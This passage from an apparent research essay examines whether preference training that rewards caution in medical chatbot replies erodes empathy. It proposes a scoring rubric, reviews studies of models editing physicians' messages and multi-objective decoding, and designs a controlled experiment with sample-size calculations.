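Clinicians' frameworks have a different gap because they are meant for speakers who already know medicine. NURSE, for example, has no step for checking medical accuracy, so a model could follow all five parts and still give dangerous advice.

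### Turning SPIKES into five scores

SPIKES is the best starting point for a rubric because it covers information and plans as well as emotions. Its first three steps need a conversation, so they don't suit a single written reply. The emotions step becomes a score for acknowledgement, the knowledge step becomes scores for accuracy and calibrated uncertainty, and the strategy step becomes a score for clear next steps. A fifth score is for avoiding reassurance that the facts don't support. The rubric below is illustrative, and nobody has validated it.

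| Score | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Ignores the patient's feelings and situation | Uses a stock phrase | Responds to something specific that the patient wrote |
| Accuracy | Contains a dangerous error | Contains a minor error or leaves out something useful | Is correct and covers the essentials |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Sounds far too sure or far too unsure | Gets some claims right | Matches each claim to the evidence |
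| Clear next steps | Gives none | Gives a step without a time or warning signs | Says what to do, when, and what would make it urgent |
| No false reassurance | Promises a good outcome | Implies more safety than the facts support | Offers only comfort that the facts support |

Suppose the man receives this reply: "After losing your father that way, of course a flutter in your chest frightens you and keeps you awake. I'm sure your heart is fine, but see your doctor if it carries on."

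The reply scores 2 on acknowledgement. It scores 1 on accuracy because it leaves out the heart tracing, and 1 on next steps because it mentions a doctor but gives no date or warning signs. It scores 0 on both calibrated uncertainty and false reassurance because it says "I'm sure your heart is fine", and nobody can be sure of that from a message. The total is 4 out of 10.

A neutral reply that explains extra heartbeats, recommends an ECG this week and lists the warning signs would score 0 for acknowledgement and 2 on each of the other four criteria, for a total of 8. Most judges would rightly prefer it. If each point adds 0.5 to the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose it 88% of the time.

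The training data would record only that the neutral reply won. The judges objected to a false promise and a missing warning, but the rejected reply also contained the acknowledgement, so DPO would make the acknowledgement less likely along with those two faults. The same judges would prefer the neutral reply with the acknowledgement added 73% of the time, but training can't pick up that preference unless a pair compares the neutral reply with and without it.

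Adding up the five scores would bring the problem back. A kind, accurate reply with no next steps totals 8, the same as the neutral reply, which doesn't address the man's fear. Developers therefore need to keep the scores separate, and probably to have different people assign them. Clinicians can judge accuracy and uncertainty, while patients and trained coders are better placed to judge acknowledgement. Replies to messages without an empathic opportunity should get no acknowledgement score, or the model will learn to offer comfort in response to routine questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food.

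### Letting a clinician write and a model edit

One way to protect the facts is to have a clinician supply them. *From Generation to Collaboration* prompted models, without further training, to make physicians' replies more empathetic. The physicians were replying to 163 messages from men who had had their prostate removed because of cancer. Only 14 of the messages could be answered from general medical knowledge. The rest needed the patient's records, which a chatbot writing from scratch would often lack.

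Four models each edited replies, using a simple prompt to add empathy and keep the meaning and style. For every editing model, two model judges rated the edited replies more empathetic than the originals in at least 94% of cases. The study measured empathy as perceived by these judges, and their ratings agreed only moderately with those of three patients.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the medical facts in each version and check whether they appeared in the other. The physicians' replies contained 934 facts.

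| Editing model | Physicians' facts that survived | Facts in the edited replies that the physician had not given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 80% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 25% |

The true losses are probably somewhat smaller than measured, because two researchers who checked the results for Llama confirmed only 73% of the facts flagged as missing and 84% of those flagged as added. The models other than Gemini added the most unsupported material to short replies.

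Stronger requests for empathy made this worse. When the researchers asked Gemini for "extreme" rather than ordinary empathy, the share of facts supported by the physician's reply fell from 91% to 78%. The model kept about the same share of the original facts, so the drop came from material it added.

Two urologists also read Llama's edits and found possible errors in 32 of the 163. The largest group, 13 replies, contained follow-up recommendations that the physician had not made. Only two contained false reassurance. The request for warmth thus produced extra referrals, a feature of cautious neutrality, so there was no trade-off between warmth and caution, at least under this prompt.

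The researchers then wrote a stricter prompt that forbade new facts, advice, warnings, follow-up suggestions and false reassurance, and asked for about the same length. The judges still found the edited replies more empathetic than the physicians' in over 90% of cases. The researchers conclude that tighter restrictions reduce empathy, but their results are mixed. Both judges found Llama's and Qwen's strictly edited replies less empathetic than their simply edited ones, while for Gemini and Mistral one judge found the strictly edited replies slightly more empathetic.

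On the 14 general questions, a very small sample, Gemini's strictly edited replies kept 99% of the physicians' facts, compared with 95% under the simple prompt and 39% when it wrote its own replies. The 39% means that Gemini's own replies left out most of what the physicians had told the patients, not that 61% of its medical advice was wrong. About 60% of the facts in those replies had no support in the physicians' replies, but some could be correct advice that the physicians had not thought of.

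The main drawback of editing is that it takes clinicians' time, since someone has to write the reply first and should check the edited version. It can't help a patient who writes at night when no doctor is available. It also preserves the physician's omissions. If the doctor forgot to tell the man when to call an ambulance, a model that followed the strict prompt would make the reply kinder without adding the warning. In a few cases, editing made replies less empathetic by removing personal details, such as a reference to an earlier conversation.

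### Choosing the tone by type of question

A developer can also match the tone to the type of message. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* assigned a professional tone to medical messages and a warm one to emotional messages. This approach needs no clinician and spares people unwanted sympathy, but every message must go into one category, and a message from someone frightened about a symptom belongs in both.

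Sorting messages by empathic opportunity would work better than sorting them by subject. The system would check whether the patient has revealed a feeling or difficulty and, if so, add an acknowledgement without changing the medical content. It would still make mistakes, because patients often describe a difficulty without naming a feeling, as most patients did in Shetty's messages.

### Combining separate objectives while the model writes

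*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) kept five qualities separate during training and combined them only when the model generated a reply. The qualities were empathy, sensitivity, a non-judgemental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. For about 23,500 prompts, other models compared two safe replies on each quality separately. One reply could therefore win on empathy and lose on truthfulness, which a single overall preference would have hidden.

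The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. When two objectives pulled its training in opposite directions, they removed the conflicting part of each update. They did not train the main model on the preferences, but they did adjust it to make harmful replies less likely. As that model writes, the reward model influences each new token:

P(next token) ∝ P₁(next token) × P₂(next token, given the weights)^(1/β)

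P₁ comes from the main model and P₂ from the reward model. The weights give the importance of the five qualities and add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence.

Suppose the main model would begin with an acknowledgement 20% of the time and with advice 80%, while the reward model, with a high weight on empathy, gives them 60% and 40%. With β at 1, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.32, so the acknowledgement's probability rises to 27% after normalizing. With β at 0.5, it rises to 36%, so a hospital could change the balance without retraining either model.

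In a test with 100 harmful or sensitive prompts, five people compared each reply with two alternatives, and the majority chose the new method's reply in 87 cases. But they made one overall choice, so the result doesn't show which quality led them to prefer it. The separate scores came from the same reward models that had labelled the training data, so the method may partly have learned to produce replies that those models score highly. None of the tests used ordinary messages from patients.

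The method's drawbacks include having to run a second model alongside the first and choose the weights. Banerjee and colleagues had people choose between weightings that GPT-4o proposed, then averaged the choices for each topic. Empathy received a weight of 0.13 for mental health and 0.16 for violence and terrorism, although they expect people to want more empathy in mental health replies. Truthfulness is also one of the weighted qualities, so a high enough weight on empathy could override it. For medical replies, accuracy and the absence of false reassurance should be minimum requirements, however kind the reply is.

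### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these designs shows whether rewarding caution removes empathy. To find out, researchers could take one model after SFT and train a separate copy on each of four sets of preferences. The sets would contain the same pairs of replies to real patients' messages and differ only in which reply is labelled as preferred. In half the pairs, the replies would differ only in hedging, and in the other half only in acknowledgement.

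| Preference set | Pairs that differ in hedging | Pairs that differ in acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging only | Hedged reply wins | Coin toss |
| Acknowledgement only | Coin toss | Acknowledging reply wins |
| Both | Hedged reply wins | Acknowledging reply wins |
| Neither | Coin toss | Coin toss |

A fifth copy would get no preference training and serve as the control. The starting model should acknowledge about half of all empathic opportunities, so that training can raise or lower that rate.

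Both replies in a pair need the same facts, advice and length. For the man with the flutter, the sentence about his father has 19 words, so the other reply needs a 19-word sentence that doesn't respond to his fear: "You describe a flutter that has come and gone since Tuesday, and you would like to know its cause." For hedging, a pair could contrast "Extra heartbeats are the likely cause" with "Extra heartbeats may be a cause". Information such as "usually harmless" should appear in both replies, because removing it would change the medical content.

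The researchers would then test all five models on new messages, some without any empathic opportunity. Patients would rate how well understood each reply made them feel. Coders who don't know which model wrote each reply would grade the response to each opportunity and count the hedges to check that the training worked. Clinicians would score the replies for accuracy, calibrated uncertainty, next steps and false reassurance.

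Comparing "hedging only" with "neither" answers the title question. If the "hedging only" model acknowledges fewer fears than the "neither" model, rewarding caution has reduced empathy even though the training didn't penalise empathy. The "both" set shows whether a separate reward for acknowledgement prevents this loss, and "acknowledgement only" shows whether that reward leads to more errors or false promises. Comparing "neither" with the control shows any change caused by the training process itself.

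#### How many raters it needs

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in patients' ratings is small but worth detecting. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size) and a two-sided 5% test, the number of raters in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% test and the 80% power. Five groups would need 1,965 people, each rating one reply. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.87, like the one between ChatGPT and human professionals, would take only 21 raters per group. A study big enough to compare chatbots with doctors can therefore easily be too small to compare two versions of a chatbot.

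The number of people needed rises if several of them rate the same reply, because their ratings are not independent. With ten raters per reply and 5% of the variation in ratings due to the reply itself, each group would need about 570 people. Testing whether a reward for acknowledgement changes the effect of hedging by 0.2 would take about 785 people per group, even with independent ratings. The coders' task is more manageable, since they would need about 385 replies from each model to detect a fall in acknowledgement from 50% to 40% of messages.

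The researchers should also repeat each training run several times with different random starting conditions. Otherwise, a difference between two models might come from one unlucky run. Adding raters would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't show whether chance in training caused it.

Real judges don't choose at random, and the replies they compare differ in many ways at once. If cautious replies in ordinary preference data also tend to be colder, training could remove acknowledgement even when the controlled experiment finds no loss. Training another copy of the model on clinicians' overall choices between unedited replies would test for this.
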